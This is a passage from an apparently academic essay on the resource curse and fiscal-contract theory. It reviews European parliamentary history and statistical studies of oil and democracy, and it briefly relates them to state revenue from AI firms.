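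Suppose the owner earns 100 a year and pays 20 in tax, and the government would like 40. After the increase he would keep 60. If his best alternative would bring him 50, he will stay whatever happens. The government can therefore ignore any objection, and since objecting costs him something, he does not bother. His silence would be easy to mistake for consent. If his best alternative would bring him 70, he can credibly threaten to leave. In general, the threat is credible if

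E > (1 − τ_H)Y,

where E is what he could earn elsewhere, Y is his income before tax and τ_H is the higher tax rate.

A credible threat still does not protect him from a government that cares only about this year. Wiens assumes that moving an investment takes a year, so the government can collect 40 once and then nothing, or 20 every year. Its choice depends on δ, the value it places on next year's money relative to this year's. It keeps the lower rate, τ_L, only if

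δ ≥ 1 − τ_L/τ_H,

which in this case means that next year's money must be worth at least half as much to it as this year's.

Oilfield owners are in a weak position by this test, because they cannot move the wells, they have already spent heavily on drilling, and officials can easily see what they produce. By 1970, Venezuela was taxing away 78 per cent of foreign oil firms' profits. Wiens points out that a dictator could hand the oilfields to private citizens, depend entirely on taxing these owners, and still ignore what they wanted.

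Wiens directs this argument at two other philosophers, Thomas Pogge and Leif Wenar, who blame the resource curse partly on international rules that let whoever holds power sell a country's resources. Pogge proposed that new democracies amend their constitutions to declare resource sales by future dictators illegitimate, with an international panel of jurists to judge which governments qualify. Wenar proposed that countries refuse to buy resources from the most repressive regimes, put tariffs on goods from countries that do buy them, and hold the proceeds in trust for those regimes' citizens. Either plan might make rulers need their citizens' taxes more, but neither would make it easier for citizens to refuse to pay. Wiens suggests that rich countries also consider how their immigration and trade policies affect the alternatives available to people in resource-rich countries.

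Pogge and Wenar are mainly concerned with accountability, which Wiens treats as one form of responsiveness. Wiens calls a government responsive only if it serves citizens' general interests because of what those citizens do or might do. A generous ruler who could safely ignore his people is therefore not responsive.

Wiens uses "exit" to mean withholding any support the government needs, including votes and military help. This broad definition helps explain why oil need not free an elected government from voters, who can still choose someone else. But it also makes the general claim hard to test, because almost any influence citizens have could count as an exit threat. The tax model is more precise, but it has only one citizen, so it leaves out how hard it is for citizens to act together.

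Wiens's *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (2013) adds that if citizens can already constrain a government before it comes to rely on resource money, those constraints should survive, as they did in Norway and Canada. Otherwise, the ruler has little reason to accept constraints later, and outsiders who urge him to reform will probably fail. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, similarly find no effect of windfalls on democracies. Dunning, unlike Wiens, expects resource money to make some democracies safer and others less safe than they would have been without it.

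### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Most early studies compared whole countries year by year. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse* (2013), suggests that researchers have learned nearly all they can from such data, and that studies within countries often have better data and more convincing ways of identifying causes. Some of the mechanisms are easier to study within countries than others.

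| Mechanism | Distinctive prediction | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes reduce demands for a say | A new tax leads to demands even if services stay the same | An experiment or reform that taxes some people and not others |
| Spending buys support | Support rises and falls with spending, whatever pays for it | A comparison of towns that receive different windfalls |
| Independent groups do not form | Organisations stay weak after the money runs out | A history of unions and business associations before, during and after a boom |
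| Oil pays for repression | People want democracy but are afraid to demand it | Anonymous surveys, together with records of security spending |
| Oil growth does not modernise society | Democracy suffers even if private owners keep the profits | A comparison of places with similar oil wealth but different ownership |
| Oil makes power more valuable | Coups become likelier, especially where oil dominates the economy | A comparison of countries before and after oil discoveries |
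| Oil reduces the elite's fear of voters | The rich face less redistribution and support fewer coups, mainly in unequal countries | Case studies of taxes, land reform and coup plots through booms and busts |
| Citizens cannot withhold what the government needs | Owners of mobile assets get better terms than owners of fixed ones | A comparison of how one government treats different industries |

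## What the history of European parliaments shows

Writers on the fiscal contract have drawn most of their evidence from England, where kings were often short of money and Parliament took nearly five centuries to gain control of public finances. The kings' shortage of money explains some parts of this history much better than others.

### England before 1688

King John granted Magna Carta in 1215, after losing a war in France and provoking his barons to revolt. Only two of its 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions left both out. But consent to taxes soon became an issue. The barons refused all ten grants that Henry III requested after 1237, and in 1297 Edward I promised to seek "common assent" for future levies. By 1400, Parliament had asked kings forty times to reconfirm Magna Carta in response to their demands for taxes.

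In some of these deals, the king gave up very little. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England at Parliament's request and received the largest tax of his reign, about £110,000. The Jews had no say in this bargain, and according to Boucoyannis, the crown had already taxed them so heavily that it had little more to gain from them.

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, looked for ways to avoid bargaining with Parliament. North and Weingast (1989) report in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the crown spent £486,000 in 1617 but had an income of only £450,000. James I and Charles I sold monopolies, titles and royal lands, and the land sales reduced their future income. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he broke the promise, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1617 he made London lenders provide a one-year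 loan of about £96,000 at 10 per cent interest, which was not repaid until 1628.

Parliament would grant taxes only on conditions that the kings refused, so the kings searched even harder for other money. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost allowed Charles I to manage without Parliament. For about forty years, the crown's need for revenue led mainly to confiscation and finally to civil war. North and Weingast think the king's opponents would probably have lost if he had had a standing army like the French and Spanish kings.

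### The settlement of 1688

Parliament restored the monarchy in 1660 and granted James II most of his revenue for life when he became king in 1685. Pincus and Robinson write in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* that he also hoped to draw money from an overseas empire with little parliamentary oversight. In 1688 the Dutch leader William of Orange invaded with the support of James's English opponents, and Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary.

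North and Weingast argue that the new arrangements let the government make promises that lenders believed. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him, or change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders had presumably come to trust the government, since it could borrow much more at lower rates.

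The interest rates are the weakest part of this evidence. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high for decades after 1688, and even rose. The Dutch could already borrow long term at under 4 per cent in the early 1690s, so some of the later fall in English rates may have been England catching up with the Dutch.

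Pincus and Robinson reply that interest rates are a poor test. A lender who distrusts a king may lend him less, or for a shorter time, rather than charge him more, because a higher rate makes default more tempting. Greater trust should then lead mainly to more lending, and lending did increase. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, adds that England had no long-term funded debt until 1693 but had £29.6 million of it by 1715. Annual tax receipts averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700.

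War with France accounts for some of this, but probably not all. Cox calculates that the loans Parliament authorised each year equalled about 5 per cent of the crown's income under James II and 75 per cent in the first years of William and Mary. In 1699–1700, when the country was at peace, the figure was still 46 per cent.

Historians also disagree about what had changed. Pincus and Robinson point out that the settlement contained few new rules, and that the Declaration of Rights asked only for "frequent" parliaments. Parliament has nevertheless met every year since 1689. Cox attributes much of its new power to time limits on taxes. It first granted William the customs revenue for only six months, for example, whereas James had received it for life. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which about £0.7 million was permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within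 a year. Discounting that sum by 10 per cent for the delay gives £2 million, so the threat was worth

2.0/2.9 ≈ 69 per cent

of annual royal income. The same calculation for James gives 7 per cent.

This is good evidence that a ruler's need for taxes can keep a parliament powerful. But Members of Parliament deliberately kept William short of money, and they could do so because an invasion had just removed a king who had plenty. Taxpayers in 1689 were therefore using power they already had to keep the ruler in need, whereas in fiscal contract theory their power comes from that need.

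### Castile and its silver

The kings of Castile, the largest part of Spain, needed the consent of their parliament, the Cortes, for new taxes, but they also had silver from Mexico and Peru. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, estimate that American revenue, nearly all of it from silver, made up about 15 per cent of the crown's income in the third quarter of the sixteenth century. The share later rose to between 20 and 25 per cent, with a peak of 29 per cent in 1587–89. Even the peak is well below the 40 per cent in Luciani's definition of an allocation state.

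Silver mattered more than these figures suggest because the king could borrow against it. Bankers set strict limits on unsecured loans to kings, and Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue. Philip II of Spain had a large income that came directly to him, so Genoese bankers lent him much more. By 1598 his long-term debt was seven times his annual revenue.

Philip could therefore start a war and ask the Cortes for taxes later, when refusing might mean defeat. In 1575 he stopped paying his short-term debts and asked for three times as much from the sales tax. The cities resisted. Then his unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, which was loyal to him, and the revolt in the Netherlands spread. The Cortes agreed to double the tax but gained almost no control over how he spent it.

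After the Armada's defeat in 1588, the Cortes granted new taxes called the *millones*, this time with conditions and a supervisory commission that the cities dominated. The crown still spent the money as it liked. From the 1620s it filled the commission with its own men, and after 1663 it called the Cortes only for ceremonies.

Drelichman and Voth conclude that silver let the Spanish crown avoid the kind of bargain England eventually reached. However, the crown was already gaining power before the great silver mines opened in the 1540s. Ferdinand and Isabella took control of church appointments and strengthened the royal courts, and Charles V defeated a major revolt of the cities in 1521.

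The later history of these parliaments also fits the theory poorly. Henriques and Palma (2021), in *Comparative European institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, counted the years each parliament met.

| Period | England | Castile | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1499 | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| 1500–1549 | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| 1550–1599 | 21 | 35 | 4 |
| 1600–1649 | 24 | 38 | 5 |
| 1650–1699 | 29 | 11 | 7 |
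| 1700–1749 | 48 | 5 | 0 |

The Cortes of Castile met most often when silver was most plentiful and almost disappeared after silver income had fallen, when the king should have needed the Cortes more. Meetings are an imperfect measure of power, as Henriques and Palma acknowledge, because a king might call a parliament just to approve what he wanted. Philip's Cortes met often partly because he had so many debts. Silver plausibly explains how he could spend without asking the Cortes first, but not why later kings, with less silver, could stop asking altogether, unless the Cortes had by then lost the means to resist.

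France is evidence against the idea that a shortage of non-tax income is enough to produce a parliament. Its kings had no silver mines in America and were often desperate for money, yet the Estates-General, the national assembly, did not meet between 1615 and 1789.

### Distance and merchants

If nearly every European ruler needed money for war, something else must explain why only some assemblies came to control that money. The political scientist David Stasavage studied European assemblies between 1250 and 1750 and found that geography made a considerable difference. Assemblies in small territories met more often and were more likely to have a say over taxes and spending. Members could travel to meetings more cheaply, and the people who sent them could more easily find out what they had done there.

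Stasavage also found that having merchants in assemblies helped governments borrow, especially when those merchants were lenders themselves. City-states such as Genoa and Cologne, where merchants sat in the assemblies, could borrow more easily than large kingdoms such as France and Castile. He similarly argues that in Britain after 1688, lenders' trust in the government depended on the strength of the Whigs, the party many of them belonged to. When the rival Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government.

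Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Portugal was smaller than England and its Cortes met far less often after 1500. Many of the city-states with the best credit were closed oligarchies whose governments answered to their lenders, a small part of the population. Stasavage suggests that oligarchy eventually held back their economies.

### Did strong kings create parliaments?

Boucoyannis objects that the usual account begins too late. England had a parliament for more than four centuries before 1688, so the Stuarts' financial troubles cannot explain its origin. In her view, parliament arose because kings were strong enough to make people attend.

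Nobles had to come to the king's court because they held their land from him, and staying away was seen as a sign of rebellion. The king ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full powers to commit them to whatever Parliament decided. The idea came from Roman law, in which a person could give an agent full powers to act for him in court. This benefited the king, because a town that had granted these powers could not later claim that it had never agreed.

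This system took a lot of administration. Counties chose their representatives in county courts overseen by the sheriff, a royal official, and English counties and towns probably held about 640 elections between 1313 and 1316 alone. They also had to pay their representatives' expenses. Few early representatives served more than once, but by the early 1400s seats were so desirable that Parliament passed laws to stop outsiders from taking them. Representation looks more like a duty that became a privilege than a right that people demanded from the beginning.

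Courts also gave powerful people a reason to care about central government. Most of Magna Carta concerned justice, property and administration, and the barons needed royal courts to settle disputes over land. Boucoyannis's *Kings as Judges* (2021) traces representative institutions to the state's ability to deliver justice across social groups. In the chapter *No Taxation of Elites, No Representative Institutions*, she uses the taxation of nobles to test whether the English state was stronger than the French.

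French assemblies often bargained harder than the English Parliament. Some refused to pay until war was imminent, and some obtained refunds when a threatened war did not happen. In 1355 the Estates won a promise of regular meetings, control over how taxes were collected and spent, and higher payments from nobles than from rich commoners. On paper, these terms were better than any the English had at the time, but the agreement collapsed because the nobles did not comply and nobody could enforce it.

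Defenders of the bargaining view can reply that kings could compel people to attend parliament but could not always compel them to agree. Henry III's barons refused him ten times. Boucoyannis answers that Henry had already taken large sums from them by other means, and that they were reacting to a king who was too strong. This only partly answers the objection, because people can resist a strong king and still gain something from his need for their consent.

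A more serious difficulty is that any advantage England gained from strong medieval kings was hard to see for over three centuries. Henriques and Palma find no evidence that political institutions in Castile and Portugal were worse than England's before the Civil War.

Boucoyannis still has the better account of how Parliament began, but the events after 1688 are much better evidence of how an existing parliament can use a ruler's need for money.

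Her objection also leaves part of rentier state theory intact. If taxation gave English nobles a reason to restrain the king, a government that stopped taxing powerful people would remove that reason.

### From property owners to mass electorates

The Parliament that won control of public money in 1689 represented few of the people it taxed. In the eighteenth century, less than a quarter of adult men in England could vote, and only 19 per cent of seats were contested in the election of 1761. Parliament repaid many of the loans of the 1690s with customs and excise duties. People without a vote also paid these duties when they bought taxed goods, and they went on paying such taxes for generations without gaining the vote.

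Income tax also fits the slogan poorly, because ordinary British workers gained representation before they paid it. Britain introduced the tax in 1799, when the electorate was small and mostly well off. Most men had the vote by 1918, but income tax did not reach most wage earners until the Second World War. Boucoyannis notes that many of the classic studies of modern democratisation mention taxation only in passing.

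The threat of revolt is one alternative explanation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that an elite afraid of revolt may extend the vote because promising better treatment is not enough. The elite can break that promise once the unrest ends, but voters can defend their gains at the next election. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed serious riots, and Sweden agreed to universal suffrage in 1918, just after revolution broke out in Germany. The theory works less well for New Zealand, which gave women the vote in 1893 without facing a threat of revolt.

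Governments may also have extended the vote because they needed soldiers. Britain's 1918 act gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and allowed those who had served in the war to vote at 19. Military service seems to have made it hard to tell men they had no stake in the country. But Russia's tsars also had a huge conscript army and gave ordinary Russians very little power, so needing soldiers was not enough on its own.

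Party competition explains some reforms that the other theories explain less well. In 1866 the British Conservatives helped to defeat a modest Liberal bill to extend the vote. A year later, as a minority government, they passed a much broader one, which roughly doubled the electorate. Benjamin Disraeli, who steered it through the Commons, wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. This kind of competition requires a parliament worth controlling, which England had partly because of earlier struggles over money.

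Revolt, party competition and mass armies explain the mass franchise better than taxation does. Revolt probably matters most where elites resisted reform until they were frightened, and party competition where elites were already fighting elections. Mass armies help to explain the wave of reforms around 1918. The explanations based on revolt and mass armies resemble the fiscal contract in that ordinary people could withhold obedience or military service, even if they had little money.

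### What a few cases can establish

Case histories show the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. The settlement of 1688 did not create Parliament, which already existed, and the silver of Potosí did not defeat the Castilian cities in 1521, because it had not yet been discovered. Detailed cases can also show how a change happened, as the record of Philip's loans and his dealings with the Cortes does for the way money from abroad weakened an assembly that still had the legal right to refuse new taxes.

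It is hard to tell from the history of European parliaments how much any one cause mattered. England lacked Castile's silver, but it also had different courts, a different nobility, a different size and different wars, so historians cannot isolate the effect of the silver. Drelichman and Voth themselves write that what would have happened without the mines "defies analysis". Scholars have also studied England so closely partly because its parliament survived, and those who base a theory on it may mistake what was unusual about England for what a parliament needed to survive.

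## What comparisons across countries show about oil and democracy

Researchers have a better chance of separating the effect of oil from other differences between countries when they compare more than a hundred countries statistically than when they study the histories of a few. Political scientists have still argued since 2001 about whether oil affects democracy at all, and much of their disagreement comes from including different years and countries in their studies.

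Most of these studies measure democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for the harshest autocracies to +10 for full democracies. The score is based on how freely citizens can take part in politics, what constraints rulers face and how well civil liberties are protected. Some researchers convert it to a scale from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100.

### The first comparisons

Ross's 2001 article began the statistical debate. Using data from 1966 to 1997, Ross found that countries that exported more fuel relative to GDP were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for income and the Muslim share of the population. The estimated effect shrank by about half or more when he also allowed for differences between regions, an early sign that the Middle East might account for much of the pattern.

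Ross's article *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) tested the tax mechanism separately, with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. People might demand a say in government because taxes are high relative to income, or because taxes are high relative to the services they get. Ross found little sign that the first led to democracy, but countries did tend to become more democratic when taxes were high relative to government spending, which Ross used as a stand-in for services. This is a problem for the simplest version of fiscal contract theory, because a government can worsen the deal for citizens by cutting services without raising any tax. A rentier state that had to cut subsidies could therefore face demands for a say even if it still taxed nobody.

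The political scientist Michael Herb objected in *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005) that such comparisons are unfair to oil states. Researchers usually compare Saudi Arabia with equally rich countries, but without oil it would be much poorer, and poor countries are less often democratic. Herb estimated how rich oil states would have been without their oil and found no consistent evidence that oil had made them less democratic overall. His approach is limited because nobody knows what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil. It also counts the democratic benefits of higher income as an effect of oil, although Inglehart's version of modernisation theory implies that income from oil brings fewer of these benefits.

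### Following each country over time

A more basic problem is that Kuwait and Denmark differ in hundreds of ways besides oil, and researchers can measure only some of them. One solution is to compare each country with itself in other years. In its simplest form, the calculation is

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + bRᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is the democracy score of country i in year t, and Rᵢₜ is its oil income. The term aᵢ, called a country fixed effect, is a separate constant for each country. It absorbs anything about the country that stays the same, such as its location or colonial history. The term gₜ does the same for events that affect every country in a given year. What remains is b, the effect of oil.

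Suppose a country's oil income rises from $1,000 to $3,000 per person while its democracy score falls from 20 to 14 out of 100. If scores in other countries rise by 4 points over the same period, the country has lost 10 points relative to them, or 5 points for each extra $1,000. This calculation uses only changes over time, so it is not affected by the country having always been less democratic than Denmark.

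Haber and Menaldo (2011) used this approach in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, with data on 163 countries that went back to 1800 for some measures. They found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their calculations pointed towards a "resource blessing". In their main one, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person went with a rise of 0.055 points a year on the 100-point scale. The same calculation implies that countries close about 8.7 per cent of the gap to their long-run level each year, so the eventual gain would be

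0.055/0.087 ≈ 0.6 points.

This is too small to matter much, but earlier studies had led people to expect a substantial loss.

Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. More resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in 8 of them and with more democracy in 19. They saw no clear pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the 53 histories could not settle the question, because most of the world was becoming more democratic at the time. An oil state that moved a little towards democracy could still have fallen behind similar countries without oil. This criticism applies to only part of Haber and Menaldo's work, since they also compared oil producers with their neighbours.

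The more important objection was that two centuries of data contain rather little information about oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

### After governments took control of the oil

Before the 1970s, most of the rent from oil outside the West went to a few large companies, often called the Seven Sisters. They controlled production in most exporting countries and shipped and sold nearly all of the world's oil. Their contracts strongly favoured them, and they could also sell oil cheaply to their own branches abroad so that the profit appeared there instead.

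Exporting governments gained bargaining power over foreign oil companies in the 1960s and 1970s, as demand grew faster than new discoveries and OPEC members began to act together. Nearly all the oil exporters in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976. Qatar, Ecuador and the United Arab Emirates set up state companies to run them, while Iraq used an existing one. Governments that seized nothing could still get better contracts, because the companies feared losing everything. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. State oil companies also made it easier for rulers to hand out favours and hide the accounts.

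Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocracies only after this change. They used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate what percentage of autocracies became democracies in an average year.

| Period | Oil income below $100 per person | At least $100 | At least $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

At the later rates, an autocracy with little or no oil would have had a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic at least once over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002. The chance would have been 29 per cent for oil producers in general and 15 per cent for those with at least $500 per person.

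Oil-producing autocracies as a whole democratised at nearly the same rate in both periods. The gap opened mainly because the rate for other autocracies more than doubled, although the rate for the largest producers also fell. This fits Andersen and Ross's suggestion that oil money helped rulers withstand the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s. It also fits any other explanation of why that wave largely missed the Middle East.

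Andersen and Ross then repeated Haber and Menaldo's main calculation but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. The small positive effect became negative, and from 1982 onwards the negative effect was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In a version that looked five years ahead, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. It is a little worrying that moving the date by four years changes the estimate so much. They expect the true date to vary between countries, since governments often took five or ten years to gain control of their oil industries.

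Even the larger figure is modest. By their estimate, oil explains about 3 per cent of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, or perhaps 4.5 per cent if it affects only autocracies.

Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took over its oil industry. Oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, which would have made governments richer even under the old contracts. Some governments took most of the profits without owning the industry, as Venezuela did by taxing foreign companies. It is therefore unclear whether owning the oil companies mattered or just receiving the money. This matters for AI because a government could tax AI firms heavily without owning them.

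### Countries missing from the data

Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any observation with missing data. Lall showed in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* that dropping these observations affected several of the best-known results. In the datasets behind the studies he re-examined, an average of 23 per cent of entries were missing, compared with 14 per cent in 114 other recent comparative politics datasets.

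Dropping incomplete observations biased studies of oil and democracy in opposite directions. Ross's 2001 article left out 42 of 157 countries, and the missing observations tended to come from autocracies with little or no oil. Those cases count against the theory that oil hinders democracy, so omitting them made oil look more harmful. Haber and Menaldo's main calculation left out data on 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never been a democracy, which made oil look less harmful.

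Lall filled the gaps by multiple imputation. A computer program uses the available data to predict each missing value, and does so many times with some random variation, which produces many complete datasets. The researcher repeats the analysis on each one and averages the results. If there are m datasets, the variance of the final estimate is

W + (1 + 1/m)B,

where W is the average variance within the datasets and B is the variance between their estimates. Suppose three datasets give estimates of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is −0.2, but its standard error is about 0.15 and not 0.1, because the datasets disagree. An effect that would have looked significant in the second dataset alone is no longer significant. In this way the method takes account of the fact that the filled-in values are guesses.

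When Lall filled in the missing data, the negative effect of oil on democracy in Ross's 2001 article fell to less than a quarter of its original size, and it was no longer statistically significant when Lall also controlled for region. The apparent positive effect in Haber and Menaldo's study disappeared too. The negative effect that Andersen and Ross had found after 1980 remained and became larger.

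Imputation works well only if the available data predict the missing data well. A secretive oil monarchy may differ from more open autocracies in ways that no dataset records. Lall's measure of how much governments relied on resource revenue is especially doubtful, because the original figures covered only 18 countries and the program had to fill in nearly all the rest. But dropping the secretive countries is usually worse, and studies with very different gaps in their data find the same date, which is reassuring.

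### Natural disasters and export prices

Following countries over time does not rule out reverse causation, because a country's politics can affect how much oil it produces, for example by scaring off investors. Two studies therefore looked for changes in resource income that a country's own politics could not have caused.

Kristopher Ramsay (2011), in *Revisiting the Resource Curse*, used natural disasters to estimate how oil income affects democracy. A hurricane can reduce the supply of oil and raise its price, which makes a distant producer richer for reasons unrelated to its politics. Ramsay estimated the part of each country's oil income that could be predicted from such disasters and compared only that part with the country's democracy score. In data on 48 producers from 1968 to 2002, higher oil income led to less democracy. The result also held when Lall filled in the missing values.

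Ramsay's study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Its estimates are suspiciously large. In the versions that control for national income, doubling a country's oil income would lower its democracy score by about a quarter of the scale. In the most demanding version, disasters are a rather weak predictor of oil income, which makes estimates of this kind unreliable. Haber and Menaldo also objected that big exporters often respond to a shortage by pumping more oil, so the method may partly be picking out big exporters.

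Caselli and Tesei used world prices instead. They identified the main export commodity of each of 131 countries, which was oil in 30 of them and coffee in 11, and followed its price from 1962 to 2009. One country's politics usually has little effect on a world price, and the results held when they left out OPEC members and other large producers.

Higher prices made autocracies more autocratic, but had less effect on those that were already more autocratic. In a weak autocracy with a Polity score of −2, a 10 per cent price rise eventually lowered the score by 1.65 points on the scale from −10 to +10. In a firmer autocracy at −6, it lowered the score by 0.8 points, and in the most entrenched autocracies it had almost no effect. This pattern remained when Caselli and Tesei excluded countries at the ends of the scale, so it does not seem to arise just because a country at −10 cannot score any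 lower. They suggest that the most entrenched rulers already spend so much on staying in power that spending more achieves little.

The main weakness is that a commodity price is not government revenue. A rise in the price of coffee may enrich farmers as well as the treasury, unless a state marketing board keeps the gain. Earlier work by Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei found that rises in the oil price moved countries that depended on oil exports towards democracy. Caselli and Tesei think the two results may be compatible, because the earlier study did not separate weak autocracies from entrenched ones, which tend to export the most oil. They may be right, but the answer can then depend heavily on how researchers group countries.

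### Blocking democracy and destroying it

A country's democracy score can stay low because an autocracy survives, or fall because a democracy weakens. Many of the studies above combine these two outcomes, but oil might affect them differently. For example, it might help a king refuse to hold elections without helping an elected president cancel them.

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested the claims together, with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They classified each country simply as a democracy or an autocracy, and estimated how its resource income as a share of GDP affected its chance of being a democracy the following year. For an autocracy, a rise of ΔR in that share multiplies the odds of becoming a democracy by about

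exp(−5.13ΔR).

If resource income rises from 25 to 50 per cent of GDP, the odds fall by about 72 per cent. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent cuts them by a little under a quarter. Even a smaller rise, from 5 to 6.25 per cent of GDP, matters if it is permanent. It would reduce a 5 per cent chance that an autocracy will be a democracy ten years later to 3.4 per cent.

For existing democracies, the figure shrinks from −5.13 to −0.25. Greater dependence on resources had no noticeable effect on whether they survived.

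Wiens and colleagues did not use country fixed effects, because with a yes-or-no outcome these would have removed every country that never changed. That was half of the sample, including 58 countries that were always autocracies. Any study of this question faces the same problem, because if oil prevents change, the countries where its effect is strongest will never change. But the alternative they chose assumes that a country's unmeasured characteristics are unrelated to its resource income, an assumption Haber and Menaldo had criticised. A standard test did not reject the assumption, but this is only weak support for it.

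They also measured resource income differently from Andersen and Ross. If two countries each receive $1,000 of oil income per person, but GDP per person is $2,000 in one and $40,000 in the other, the first depends on oil for half of its GDP and the second for 2.5 per cent. Dependence is closer to what fiscal contract theory is about, but it makes poor countries look oil-rich, and they may be autocratic for other reasons. Neither measure shows how much money the government actually receives. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal tried to fix this in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (2018) by using a new and more complete dataset of government revenue. They too found that reliance on non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy.

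In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009), Kevin Morrison had argued instead that non-tax revenue makes any regime more stable, because a democracy can use it to tax the rich less and a dictatorship can use it to spend more on the poor. Data from 1960 to 2002 seemed to support this. However, Morrison counted any move of three points on the Polity scale within three years, in either direction, as a change of regime, which includes many reforms and crackdowns that left a dictatorship in place. The analysis also left out 79 per cent of the observations because of missing values, including moves towards autocracy in 60 oil-producing countries. When Lall filled in the missing values, the general stabilising effect disappeared. Non-tax revenue still made dictatorships more stable, but no longer clearly did so for democracies.

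Ross came to yet another view in *The Oil Curse* (2012), which suggests that oil helps whoever is in office. A dictator can use it to stay in power, and an elected leader can use it to buy enough support to remove the limits on his power. Ross estimates that doubling oil income lowers the odds that a dictatorship becomes democratic by about 12 per cent and raises the odds that a democracy fails by about 9 per cent. The data give no good reason to think that rich democracies are safer. The estimated effect on the odds of failure was slightly higher for richer democracies than for those with incomes below $5,000 per person, but much less precise. It was therefore statistically significant only for the poorer group, which Lall takes as a sign that oil may threaten only poor democracies.

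The survival of an autocracy may also have little to do with its citizens. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) studied 280 autocratic regimes and separated those that gave way to democracy from those that gave way to another dictatorship. When a country's oil income rose, its regime became less likely to lose power to a rival dictatorship, but not clearly less likely to lose it to democracy. After Lall filled in the missing data, higher oil income went with a lower risk of both, though the evidence was weaker for democracy. Oil-rich autocracies may therefore last partly because their rulers can pay their generals, which would help those rulers even if taxes had never given citizens any leverage.

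### What survives

Smith and Waldner (2021) raise the most serious remaining doubt about the evidence on autocracies. They argue that other researchers have mistaken the effects of particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect of oil. Some other results support them. Of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross identify as significant oil producers continuously since 1960, six border the Persian Gulf. Four of the other five, the United States, Canada, Trinidad and Venezuela, were democracies for most of that time. In Ross's own 2012 estimates, oil made Latin American dictatorships more likely to become democratic, which fits Dunning's argument that oil can make elites in very unequal societies less afraid of voters.

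Fixed effects control for permanent features of the Gulf, such as its religion or its distance from Europe, but not for factors that began to matter around 1980, such as foreign military protection for its monarchies. Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of that protection from the effect of oil, since foreign powers protect those monarchies partly because of their oil.

There is still fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocracies last since about 1980. It appears in simple counts of transitions, in comparisons of countries with their own past, and in studies that use disasters and prices to rule out reverse causation. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the effect is probably moderate, it may not hold in Latin America, and there is little sign of it before the 1970s. These studies also don't establish that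 low taxes are the reason for the effect.

The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weak. Ross finds that oil makes them more likely to fail, while Morrison finds that it makes them less likely to. Two other studies, one by Wiens and colleagues and one by Caselli and Tesei, find that it makes no difference. There are also few cases to study. Wiens and colleagues count only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy in almost two centuries, and most of these happened in countries that had little oil or had young and fragile institutions.

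In the data that Wiens and colleagues used, every country whose resource income averaged at least a quarter of GDP was an autocracy. (The data leave out diamonds, the main export of Botswana, which is a democracy.) Their finding that resources do no harm to democracies comes from countries that depended on them much less, so it does not show that an established democracy could safely come to depend on such income. A democracy that got most of its public revenue from AI firms would be well outside the range of those countries.

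## What local windfalls and experiments show

Comparing two towns in Brazil avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries, because the towns have the same constitution, courts, currency and president. Governments also tend to divide money among towns by formula, which can leave two very similar towns with very different budgets. In experiments, researchers can go further and decide at random who has to pay a tax.

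### Extra money for town halls

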